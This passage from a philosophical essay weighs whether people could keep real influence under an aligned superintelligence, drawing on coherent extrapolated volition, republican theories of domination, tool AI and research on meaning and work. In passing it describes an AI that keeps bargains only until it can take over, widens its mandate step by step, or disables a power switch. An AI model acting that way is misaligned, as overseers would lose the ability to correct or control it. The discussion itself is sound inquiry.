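Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way around this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him with an empty box. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the truth, which is box B.

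Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people change their minds by living and arguing with others, which the AI would miss if it modeled each person alone. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example. Nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree on not being killed for raw materials, but probably not on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere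 with the toppings.

Part of the motive is to stop the people who build the AI from imposing their own views. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. If they told it to promote glorious deaths in battle, they would ruin the future for everyone after them. They would do better to have it work out what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to have no more say than anyone else. He also intended the process only as a starting point. If it found that people would prefer another arrangement, it would replace itself with that one or shut down.

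The proposal gives humanity one kind of real influence, because what the AI does depends on what people are like. If humans had cared more about music and less about exploring, there might be concert halls around the star instead of cities. But a surgeon's choice of blood for a transfusion also depends on what the patient is like, and the patient doesn't choose the treatment by being type O. Values are closer to people's agency than blood types are, since people have argued about their values and sometimes revised them. Still, Kahane says that importance is good for someone only if it reflects her directed agency, and he seems to want more than this, because people don't direct the future merely by having a character that an AI can study.

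Suppose Fred has quarrelled with his sister and can't find the words to apologise. A machine works out exactly the letter he would write after a month's reflection, and sends it to her. He would have been proud of every sentence. But Fred hasn't apologised, and his sister would be right to feel cheated if she found out. If the machine had shown him the letter first, and he had recognised what he had been trying to say and signed it, the apology would have been his, even though he hadn't written a word of it.

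The signed letter is Fred's because he actually endorses it. Hypothetical wishes can therefore amount to something like authorship when people can recognise them as their own. Yudkowsky distinguishes volitions by their "distance" from the person. A volition is at a short distance if the person would readily agree once somebody explained it, as Fred would about the boxes. At a medium distance, the person would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, their present self would find it "blankly incomprehensible". Yudkowsky says that people helping a friend should stay within the short distance, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks AI needs different precautions, but he would still give more distant wishes less weight. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we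 can't grasp, that may be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it isn't much of a reason to fill everyone's life with them.

People's decisions can be their own even if their younger selves couldn't have understood them. A physicist's theory is hers, although it would have baffled her at seven, because she did the learning in between. But when an AI extrapolates how humanity would grow up, nobody lives through that growing up. Similarly, a novel that Fred would have written after ten years' work isn't his if a machine calculates it overnight.

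Where humanity's future course depends on choices that people haven't yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep the options open and wait for them to choose. People would then shape that part of the future in the ordinary sense, by making the choices themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition would therefore give people more influence than the scenario does, but only because the AI would leave some decisions to them.

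### What ants would ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how well alignment could work if a superintelligence were as far above people as people are above ants. He imagines humans who serve ants and write memoirs about it. He takes alignment to mean doing what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", rather than what a kind human would think best for them.

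In the first memoir, the humans do only what ants would ask for, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. They have never studied medicine, because no ant could have asked them to, so the colonies collapse when a disease strikes. In another memoir, the humans understand infection but may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and the colonies still collapse. Humans who may only give information do no better, because they can't explain infectious disease to an ant.

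More freedom brings other problems. Some humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would hate this if they could understand it, but they have no concept of a farm. In a gentler memoir, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and may change everything else. They spread through the galaxy to protect one species on one planet, and the ants never learn what a planet is.

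The last memoir describes something close to coherent extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, because time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about whether ants would want this, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

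His examples suggest a trade-off between authorship and benefit. A helper that does only what ants can ask for or recognise follows their wishes but leaves most of the possible good undone. The further it goes beyond that, the more it can do for them, but the less its choices depend on anything an ant wanted. The people in the scenario live very well, so if the comparison holds, their helper goes far beyond what they can ask for or recognise.

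The comparison with ants may not hold completely, because people can ask for things they don't yet understand. A patient can tell her surgeon to do whatever he thinks is best, and humanity could tell a superintelligence to find out what is worth doing and do it. People can also learn, so with enough education they might understand some of what a superintelligence knows. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will surpass us only in ways we could learn to understand, but he sees no reason to be confident of it. He points out that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. An open-ended instruction doesn't restore much authorship either, because the patient who gives one has decided to have an operation but not how it will be done.

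The trade-off also depends on whether some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, as moral realists believe. Conitzer suggests that if they are right, people could feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence, since it would probably be better than we are at discovering what is right. He adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

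Even if the moral truth were better for us than that, humanity's claim to the result would be weaker, because an AI that simply found out what was right and did it would do much the same whoever had built it. Intelligent octopuses who built such an AI would have got the same cities around the same star. The AI's decisions reflect humanity in particular only to the extent that they rest on values other builders might not have shared, such as a fondness for music, or for living in cities at all.

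## Whether human influence can be kept real when AI could do better

An aligned superintelligence could leave some decisions to us. Suppose it runs the rest of the galaxy but gives people Mars, where they decide who settles, what laws the settlers live under, and whether to thaw the planet. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the Minds leave humans nothing important to do, but only if people's decisions change what happens on Mars and their mistakes have consequences. It would also matter whether the AI could take the planet back at any time.

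Other people would rather build only AI with no aims of its own, enhance human minds until they can share in the large decisions, or keep those decisions open until people have thought them through.

### Leaving people a sphere of their own

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), another of his posts on Fun Theory, Yudkowsky says he thinks help from a much stronger agent can go wrong in two ways. People may stop making an effort because they are sure that someone will rescue them, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Or the help may be so precise that what people get no longer depends on what they choose. For example, if the settlers build a dome badly and the AI secretly mends it every night, careful and careless builders end up with the same dome.

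His example of the broken link is an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned nearly all the money, but if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. Now suppose it gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what it predicts. You earn your $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI has given you 4,000 times as much, yet it leaves you more in control, because you would have had $999,750 less if you hadn't earned it.

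Yudkowsky admits that this makes his preference depend on how the AI reaches its decision, since an AI could hand over the same sum for different reasons. One of his readers suggested that the preference could depend only on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. By this simpler test, the Mars settlers' choices change the outcome if the AI would not have compensated had they chosen differently.

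To pass this test, the AI has to let some things go wrong, but it doesn't have to let anyone die. A mountain rescue helicopter brings injured climbers down without carrying them to the summit. The AI could likewise evacuate the settlers from a failing dome without saving the dome. The settlers would keep their lives but lose ten years' work and a town they loved, so they would still have something real at stake.

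Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that the AI improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. He took the idea from courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. Nobody asks for their aeroplane to be exempt from gravity, because they know it won't be. People could learn the improved rules and use them to shape their own futures, in a world "free of meddling gods".

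A reader doubted that rules this good could also be simple. A lake that never drowned anyone would have to distinguish a struggling swimmer from a playful one, which would make it much like a lifeguard. Another comment pointed out that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict judges because judges think much as they do. People would find it harder to predict a judge far cleverer than they are.

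### What the AI's restraint would cost

Yudkowsky makes an exception for cancer. He says that if he were trying to cure it, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. This exception could cover much of what people now regard as important work.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. An AI could cure it today, and human researchers working alone would need 30 years. If the cure is left to them, 3 million people will die, or about 274 for each day of delay. If the AI gave them enough hints to finish in three years, 300,000 people would still die. The researchers' work would be important, because patients really would depend on them as long as the AI wasn't used to cure the disease. But a woman dying in the twelfth year could ask why it wasn't used, and nobody could decently tell her it was because the researchers needed people to depend on them.

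When an AI leaves a decision to people, the expected loss is how much worse they would decide than the AI. This loss can be small even when a great deal is at stake. Suppose a Martian settlement would be worth 100 under a constitution that banned slavery and 10 under one that allowed it. If people would choose the ban 99 times out of 100, letting them choose loses 0.9 on average, although their choice makes a difference of 90. However, the loss would fall on the slaves, who may not share the founders' interest in making history. The AI could forbid slavery and leave the rest of the constitution open. But if it removed every option much worse than the best, people could choose only between options that were about equally good.

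Leaving people to choose between equally good options loses nothing, because the AI has no better answer. It may be equally good for Martians to build their culture around music or mathematics, and to live in one great city or a thousand villages. Leaving games to people also does little harm, but only because so little depends on the games.

It is less clear that choosing between equally good futures makes anyone significant. On Kahane's Value Impact view, such a choice makes no difference to the total value, so it seems no more important than moving lifeless planets around. But as Kahane suggests in Napoleon's case, someone might also be important for changing which things have value. By that standard the Martians' choice is important, since it settles what millions of people will spend their lives doing. This seems the better answer, because a couple choosing between two equally good countries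 to raise their children in wouldn't think the choice trivial.

People could therefore decide much of what the future is like without causing any deaths. But they would be much less responsible for making it good, because the AI would already have ruled out the bad options. Someone who wants humanity to save the world, or at least to be able to ruin it, would have to accept harm like that in the disease example.

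### The kindly master

People might control even a well-chosen sphere only for as long as the AI allowed it. Republican political philosophers, named for the Roman republic and not a modern party, hold that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her choices at will. They consider having such power over someone domination, even if it is never used.

Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) describes an employee whose boss could sack her for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with permission. In an interview with Persuasion, he gives the example of the British Parliament, which in the 1760s repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to tax them as it wished. Parliament was a "kindly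 boss" to the colonists, but it kept its power over them.

An AI that could take Mars back but chooses not to would be in Parliament's position. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. *The Solved World*, a Substack essay, similarly objects that the areas of life an AI preserves for human self-determination are "enclosures", however large and comfortable, because the AI has set the terms on which people act.

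The AI might also take the sphere back little by little. It could start with the hospitals, where lives are at risk, then move on to the water supply and the courts, with a good reason each time. Rost expects constant pressure to widen the mandate of an agent that is better than any human institution at every task. If each step were small enough, people might not notice until they had lost control of Mars.

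The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that republicans would remedy domination by limiting a master's unchecked power or other people's dependence on him, rather than by making him kinder. It borrows an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads for it sooner. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he has to answer to her for how he uses the key. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican account to AI, calls this kind of reciprocal power over whoever governs you "antipower".

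An AI bound by rules that people can enforce differs from one that merely chooses not to interfere. For example, if the AI's machines entered Martian orbit without permission, people might be able to cut off the machines' power. Because people could enforce the rule, settlers on Mars would hold the planet by right.

But people probably could not enforce anything against a superintelligence. Rost argues that the usual checks on power, such as courts, audits and the right to dismiss, all depend on people understanding what the powerful are doing, so a large and permanent gap in ability would weaken them together. He thinks institutional design might still limit the scope of an AI's authority, though in his view nobody yet has a theory of how to avoid domination across such a gap.

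A simple rule would help, because people could police a ban on machines on Mars more easily than a duty to act for their good, just as a tenant can tell whether her landlord has been in the flat without understanding his finances. Pettit doesn't demand perfect protection. He allows that social norms, or the prospect of being snubbed, may be enough to restrain the rich. But a snub wouldn't restrain a superintelligence, and people would ultimately be relying on its goodwill, since it could presumably disable a power switch if it wanted to.

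Whether that is good enough depends on what makes power arbitrary, which republicans disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that power isn't arbitrary if effective and publicly known rules reliably control it across a wide range of circumstances. An AI might meet this condition if its designers built respect for the rule into it firmly enough. Others hold that the people concerned must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. On their view, an AI that nobody could correct would still be a master, even if it were incapable of breaking the rule.

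Depending on an AI's permission threatens people's freedom more than their significance. An employee's speech might swing an election even though her boss could have stopped it. Likewise, if the AI left settlers on Mars alone for a thousand years, they would have made a thousand years of Martian history, though they would have no assurance that it would leave them alone for the next thousand.

### Building only tools

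Only an agent can dominate anyone, so people could avoid being dominated by AI if they built AI that isn't an agent. Such a tool AI answers questions and does what people ask, but pursues no aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path. One danger it describes is that an agent bent on preserving itself would probably keep a bargain with people only until it could take over. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes reforms that prioritize tool-like systems over agents, as part of a wider plan for an economy that doesn't depend on growth.

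Tools deal with the disease much better than restraint does. If the tool is capable enough, people can ask it for a cure and have one today. People's choices also have real stakes, because no AI will overrule a foolish request. Whoever owned the tool might dominate everyone else, but people would then be ruled by a human rather than an AI.

If people always took an AI tool's advice, for example on what to do with the Andromeda galaxy, they would have little more influence than if an AI agent had decided for them. They would keep much more influence if they chose the ends themselves and used tools to find the means, as a driver picks the destination and lets the satnav plan the route. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly distinguishes tools that give people more options from tools that replace their decisions. It also points out that what people learn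 and practise depends on the AI systems around them. A generation that had never settled a hard question without help might also be bad at choosing ends.

This kind of influence needs no AI's permission, but it lasts only until one developer builds an agent, and developers would be strongly tempted to do so. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* raises the worry that groups that keep humans in charge will systematically lose out to groups that don't. A company that waited for its board to meet could hardly compete with one whose AI closed deals in seconds. Tools would therefore secure lasting human influence only under a permanent worldwide ban on agents. If only a superintelligence could reliably enforce that ban, people would again depend on an AI's restraint, though perhaps only in that one matter.

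### Growing up

Some critics of republicanism cite parents' great power over small children to show that freedom from such power isn't always good. Parental power is acceptable partly because children grow up. Enhancement would allow humanity to do the same. People might use drugs, implants or computer versions of their own minds to become intelligent enough to follow the AI's reasoning, dispute it and share its decisions. The gap in ability that worries Rost would then be temporary.

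No one would have to die for this, since the AI could cure the disease today and share the larger decisions later. People would depend on its permission at first, because it could refuse to let them grow. That would end only if they came to match the AI in power as well as intelligence. A grown man whose father can evict him at any moment isn't independent, however clever he is. If people gained both, their influence could last even if a ban or the AI's goodwill did not.

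Enhancement might still give people less influence than they hope. If enhanced people reasoned as well as the AI and knew the same facts, they might agree with it about nearly everything, so including them would rarely change a decision. They would matter most where good reasoning leaves several answers open, as in the choice between music and mathematics on Mars. They would at least understand the other decisions and could endorse them. People who declined enhancement would not gain this understanding.

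Growing up might also take a long time. Yudkowsky wants people to grow, but he prefers to think about changing their surroundings before changing the people themselves, which he would do slowly. If growing up took ten thousand years, the AI could have settled most of the important questions by then.

### Holding the large decisions open

People who need time to grow, or just to think, could ask the AI to handle urgent matters and postpone anything irreversible. William MacAskill describes a goal of this kind in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life, and to the high ground that lost travellers head for to look around.

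MacAskill contrasts aiming for a viatopia with designing a utopia. He objects to the latter because people in every generation have been confident about the perfect society, and their descendants have found it appalling. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that making today's best guesses permanent could also make permanent any errors we can't yet see. He doesn't think it is enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time either, because many will arrive at once in the transition to superintelligence, and society will have to choose, for instance, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still open, and public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

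Some of the largest decisions could wait with little loss. For example, the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a thousand years of debate would lengthen the time until the first ships arrived by at most 0.04 percent. People could debate such a decision without anyone dying because of the delay. They might still decide worse than the AI would, but they could ask for its advice.

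Readers of MacAskill's essay doubted that the deliberation would go well. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. David Mathers asked why anyone who is bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. One answer is that people can recognise some improvements without knowing what the ideal society looks like, and avoiding war and catastrophe seems to be such an improvement. It is harder to know how to run a debate that would lead people to the truth about what to do with a galaxy.

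In the notes to the version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* with readers' comments, MacAskill (2026) defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This definition doesn't require people to do the steering. In the invented example used earlier, humanity would achieve 40 out of 100 by itself and an aligned superintelligence would achieve 95, so only the society run by the AI would be a viatopia. But by an outcome MacAskill means the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a history is much worse if people didn't make it themselves would have to change the numbers, and might reach a different verdict.

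A viatopia is meant to be a waystation, so it secures human influence only for a period. MacAskill thinks the period of reflection might be quite short, since superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. But if AIs did a thousand years' worth of thinking in three years, people would do little more than read the conclusions. A slower process would give many generations a say. If a superintelligence kept the decisions open for them, though, they would have that say only with its permission, unless they could enforce the arrangement or the AIs they had built were only tools.

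The people who made the final decision about Andromeda would influence the future more than anyone in history. People born afterwards would live with the results and, like people in the scenario, have no large decisions left to make. The deciders could leave some galaxies for later generations to settle, but they would have to trust each generation to do the same.

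## What psychology and social research show about the need to matter

Keeping large decisions in human hands could cause serious harm. In the disease example, it led to 300,000 deaths even when the AI gave researchers generous hints. Whether people should accept such losses depends partly on whether they need to make a difference, and on what scale. Nobody has lived under an aligned superintelligence, so the evidence comes from people in other situations, such as unemployed villagers and Go players who lost to a machine.

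### Feeling that one's life matters

Psychologists call a person's sense that her existence makes a difference "mattering". Many think that when people judge their lives meaningful, they draw on this feeling and two others: coherence, the feeling that their experiences make sense, and purpose, the feeling of having aims to work towards. Costin and Vignoles (2020), in *Meaning Is About Mattering*, tested which of these feelings comes before a judgement that life is meaningful.

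Costin and Vignoles began with an online questionnaire that 314 people started and 166 finished. People who felt more purpose and felt that they mattered more judged their lives more meaningful, even after accounting for mood. But a single survey can't show whether feeling that you matter makes life seem meaningful or the other way round. So they questioned 168 students twice, a month apart, then registered their predictions in advance and repeated the study with 442 paid online respondents. About three quarters of each group answered the second time.

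In both groups, people who scored higher on mattering in the first month found life more meaningful in the second than people who had given the same earlier answers about meaning, purpose and coherence. Scoring one standard deviation higher on mattering predicted a meaning score about a fifth of a standard deviation higher a month later (the coefficients were 0.22 and 0.21). Purpose and coherence did not clearly predict later meaning in this way.

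That is a modest effect, and the fact that mattering came before meaning doesn't prove that it was the cause. The two later studies didn't control for mood, so someone recovering from depression might feel that she matters in March and that her life has meaning in April, without the first feeling causing the second. In a follow-up with a different design, *What do people find most meaningful?*, Costin and Vignoles (2021) asked 610 people in three samples about their own beliefs, values, attitudes and identities. People found the most meaning in those that gave them purpose, followed by those that made them feel they mattered.

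The 2020 result is limited evidence about influence because of how the questions are worded. Baylor University's *Meaning in Life* (2024) reproduces the scale, and all four of its mattering items mention the universe or the "grand scheme". For one item, people rate how far they agree that "Given the vastness of the universe, my life does not matter." No item covers whether a person's children or colleagues need her, or whether she has any causal influence, although Costin and Vignoles describe mattering partly as the feeling that one's actions make a difference. A woman who believes that God made her for a reason could get the top score on every item without thinking that she has changed anything. The result therefore suggests that people want to matter on a large scale, but not that they want to steer anything.

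### Mattering to the universe and to other people

When nobody mentions the universe, people seem to think about mattering on a smaller scale. Prinzing and Fredrickson (2021), in *What does it mean to matter?*, asked more than 1,000 online workers and undergraduates whether their lives mattered and had them explain their answers. As Prinzing and Fredrickson had predicted, most mentioned their effect on other people, and very few mentioned the grand scheme of things. They had also predicted that well-being would depend more on mattering to others than on mattering to the universe, but they found the opposite.

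One possible explanation is that nearly everyone agrees that they matter to somebody, so the answers vary too little to predict much. People who agree that they matter to the universe may also be expressing general contentment or religious faith. In Costin and Vignoles's largest sample, religious people scored higher than others on both meaning and mattering. *More Than a Momentary Blip in the Universe?* (Prinzing et al., 2021) examined this connection in five studies with 3,141 participants. A sense of mattering to others explained part of the link between religion and meaning, while cosmic mattering explained all of it.

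This bears directly on Yudkowsky's complaint about Narnia and Christianity. People who believe that a good and far more powerful being governs the universe tend to feel that they matter more, not less. In PsyPost's *New psychology study provides insight into why religion boosts meaning in life*, one of the study's authors notes that almost all the religious participants were Christians, Jews or Muslims, so most of them presumably believed in such a being.

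The comparison with a superintelligence is incomplete, because believers usually think that God created them deliberately and cares what they choose. Some think their choices have eternal consequences. An aligned superintelligence could care about people, but it couldn't honestly tell them that it had made them for a purpose. The studies also don't show that religion makes people feel that they matter, since people who already feel this way may find religion easier to believe. Still, the studies are evidence that some people can feel significant under a benevolent superior.

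People may also find life meaningful without thinking about their own importance. *A Life Imbued with Significance*, from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, describes research on "experiential significance", roughly the sense that experiences such as seeing a landscape are worth having for their own sake. People who had more of it found life more meaningful, even after researchers accounted for how much they felt they mattered to others. This supports Bostrom's hope that appreciation could partly replace contribution as a source of meaning. But most participants presumably had friends or relatives who depended on them, so the research doesn't show that appreciation would be enough for someone whom nobody needed.

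### When work disappears

Unemployment is the most familiar case of people losing a useful role, but it usually takes away income and status as well. The classic study is of Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory had closed by 1930. About three quarters of its 478 families had no one in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, who published their findings in 1933, watched how the villagers spent their days, read their diaries, and timed how fast they walked down the main street.

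The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans roughly halved in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men lost track of time and could hardly say what they had done all morning. Women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run, and they walked faster and stopped less often than the men. That difference fits the idea that people do better when somebody needs them.

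Poverty could explain much of the rest. The families that the researchers called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, and those they called apathetic had about 19. Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job gives people a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a part in some collective purpose. Only the last is much like making a difference. People in the scenario could get company from a choir and a timetable from a school.

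In October 2020 Austria's public employment service returned to the same place and offered a paid job to everyone who had been out of work for at least a year. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 participants to start either immediately or four months later. People already in the jobs reported more income and security than those still waiting. They also reported higher status, more structured days, more company and a stronger sense of collective purpose, but their physical health was no better.

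These jobs existed because people wanted them, like the factory supervision that Banks imagined in the Culture. Cordasco and Véliz predict that people would lose self-esteem if a policy existed only to keep them useful, but the participants' sense of status and purpose rose. However, they did work, such as renovation and gardening, that nobody else was about to do. They might have felt differently if a machine had been available to do the same work in a minute. And since the job provided income, company and usefulness together, we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed.

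Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested whether work helps people beyond the income it provides, in a trial with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved psychological well-being considerably more than money did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The benefit beyond the wage could come from being useful, but in a camp where most people had almost nothing to do, it could equally come from having a reason to get up.

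Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used a long-running German household survey to follow unemployed people into retirement. These people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although retirement gave them nothing new to do and nobody needed them more than before. The most likely explanation is that their status changed, because they no longer counted as people who ought to have a job. This part of the harm of unemployment should disappear in the scenario, where nobody would expect anyone to work.

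*Purpose and Meaning in Life in Older Age*, an analysis of 401 studies from sixty years of research, found that purpose and meaning rise slightly with age. We might expect them to fall if losing useful work destroyed meaning. But the rise may partly reflect the fact that people with a stronger sense of purpose tend to live longer, and so make up more of the oldest samples. Many old people are also still needed by their families or can look back on decades when they were, unlike a twenty-year-old who had never been useful to anyone.

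### After machines won at chess and Go

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. People kept playing, as Lederman says, and more of them play now than ever. Chess.com alone passed 100 million members in December 2022. But hardly any of those members could have beaten Kasparov, so a stronger machine didn't change their own place in the game. Similarly, an AI in charge of the galaxy would take little individual influence from people who already have almost none.

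Professional Go players are a better test because they have spent their lives trying to be the best. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied how the quality of human play changed afterward, using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning compared with the program's own choice.

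Human Go play improved markedly after superhuman Go programs arrived. Players also made more moves nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves were increasingly good. This is some evidence against the fear in *All Play and No Work?* that AI will lead to a great deskilling, at least for people who still have a reason to practise. Professional Go players have one because audiences and sponsors still pay to watch humans compete.

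Better moves don't necessarily show better thinking, though. In another study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 professional moves and found that the gains were largest early in the game. Openings are the easiest part to memorise, so some players may have learned what the program recommends without understanding why, which a perfectionist would value much less.

Neither study measured whether the players still cared. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged thirty-six, saying that even if he became the best player in the world there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art that two people make together, and he thought people had lost much of their awe at originality because of AI. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his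 only reason for retiring.

Lee minded losing first place, but he also minded what had happened to the art, which is not a complaint about rank. Shin Jin-seo, a younger South Korean who was fifteen at the time of the AlphaGo match, became the world's leading player after studying with AI so closely that fans nicknamed him "Shintelligence". Two careers are weak evidence, but they fit Scripter's suggestion that people suffer most when the meaning of an activity changes after they have built their lives around it.

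Go also differs from the scenario in that nobody ever needed a Go player to save a life or decide a constitution. Players lost a claim to be the best without losing any practical use, which probably makes the loss easier to bear.

### Overtaken in research

A mathematician or an engineer can lose both. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, described a human version of this in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

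Thurston thought there were still problems left to solve. He concluded that he had produced results faster than other people could understand them, and that mathematicians wanted understanding from one another more than anything else. When he moved to another area, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and building tools that others could use, and a community grew around them. If he was right, people may be able to accept that someone is far better than they are, as long as they can follow what that person is doing and see something left to do.

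An aligned superintelligence could explain its proofs much more patiently than any human, but it would be less able to leave people something to do. Mathematicians who abandoned foliations after Thurston's work on them could move to a subject he hadn't touched. Under a superintelligence there might be no such subject, unless the AI deliberately stayed out of one.

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an engineer who has come to dread colleagues asking why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When he does, Claude usually produces an impressive solution within minutes. He minds that the people around him no longer treat him as an authority, not that he gets the solution from Claude. He has begun to feel interchangeable or even obsolete.

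The engineer's loss of status differs from the shame of being unemployed, which should fade when nobody has a job. This loss would spread to everyone, because no one would need anyone else's expert opinion. People could still admire a colleague's skill, as they admire a chess champion's, but they wouldn't depend on her judgement.

### What people expect

Surveys show that many people expect AI to weaken abilities they value, but few surveys cover humanity's place in the world. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% expected AI to make people worse and 5% better. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives. This is different from wanting humanity to decide the future of the galaxy, because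 someone could have all the control she wants over her phone and medical records in a future that humanity doesn't steer.

In 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center published a survey of about 300 experts on how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. More experts expected harm than benefit for nine of the traits, including people's sense of agency and their sense of identity, meaning and purpose. The respondents were invited experts who chose to reply, not a random sample, and they were considering the next decade rather than a world where everything is already going well.

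The centre's next canvassing is harder to use as a measure of opinion, because its questions draw out worries without counting how many people have them. According to Imagining the Digital Future's *AI is moving into intimate life* (2026), the centre asked experts in January 2026 how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with" change, and what new vulnerabilities might arise. But one respondent, Stephen Downes, sees the end of being needed as a sign of success. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, he writes that if the world still needs leaders, educators and professionals, the AI revolution will have failed.

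People may also predict poorly how they would feel about losing their usefulness. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) found that academics greatly overestimated how unhappy they would be years after failing to get a permanent post. People asked to imagine this loss could easily make the same mistake, by picturing the day they hear the news rather than an ordinary day ten years later.

### Whether meaning depends on being needed

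In *Obsolescence without hostility*, Mishra (2026) gives a sociological reason to think that people wouldn't simply adapt. He argues that scarcity has always forced people to help produce what their society needs. This work gave them roles, such as farmer or midwife, that brought recognition and purpose. If AI does everything better and no longer needs human help, people's actions stop being "causally load-bearing" for what happens to society, and those roles lose their basis.

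Existentialists would reply that people can create meaning by choosing their own projects. Mishra doubts that this could work for a whole society, because he thinks meaning needs differences that other people recognise and a future that depends on what someone does. He also expects AI to make people's activities more alike, because when everyone can find the best way of doing something, the alternatives die out without anyone having to impose it. He calls the possible result "extinction by success", in which humans become irrelevant without anyone attacking them. He presents this as plausible in the long run if AI reaches that level, not as a forecast for the next few years.

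The findings on work support part of the argument. The men of Marienthal declined when they had no role, while the women who still had one kept going. Refugees did better when they were given work than when they were given the same amount of money without it. Most of Prinzing and Fredrickson's participants mentioned other people when explaining why they mattered.

But these findings concern being needed by a family, an employer or a village, while Mishra's argument is about shaping what happens to society as a whole. People could lose that influence and keep their smaller roles. The girl who wants her own father to read to her would still need him. Her need doesn't come from scarcity, and nothing in the research suggests that a role must come from scarcity to give someone meaning. Retirement and old age suggest that people can also lose much of their economic usefulness without finding life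 less meaningful.

Go provides a small test of his claim about uniformity, with mixed results. Shin and colleagues found more new moves after AlphaGo, which looks like greater variety, but Choi and colleagues found that players increasingly agreed with the program's suggestions. These findings are compatible because a move can be new to human Go and still be the one that every professional now plays. Lee's complaint about originality fits this. However, Go players have reason to converge on the same methods because they all want to win, whereas people deciding how to live want different things, so an AI that served their wishes would have no single best life to recommend.

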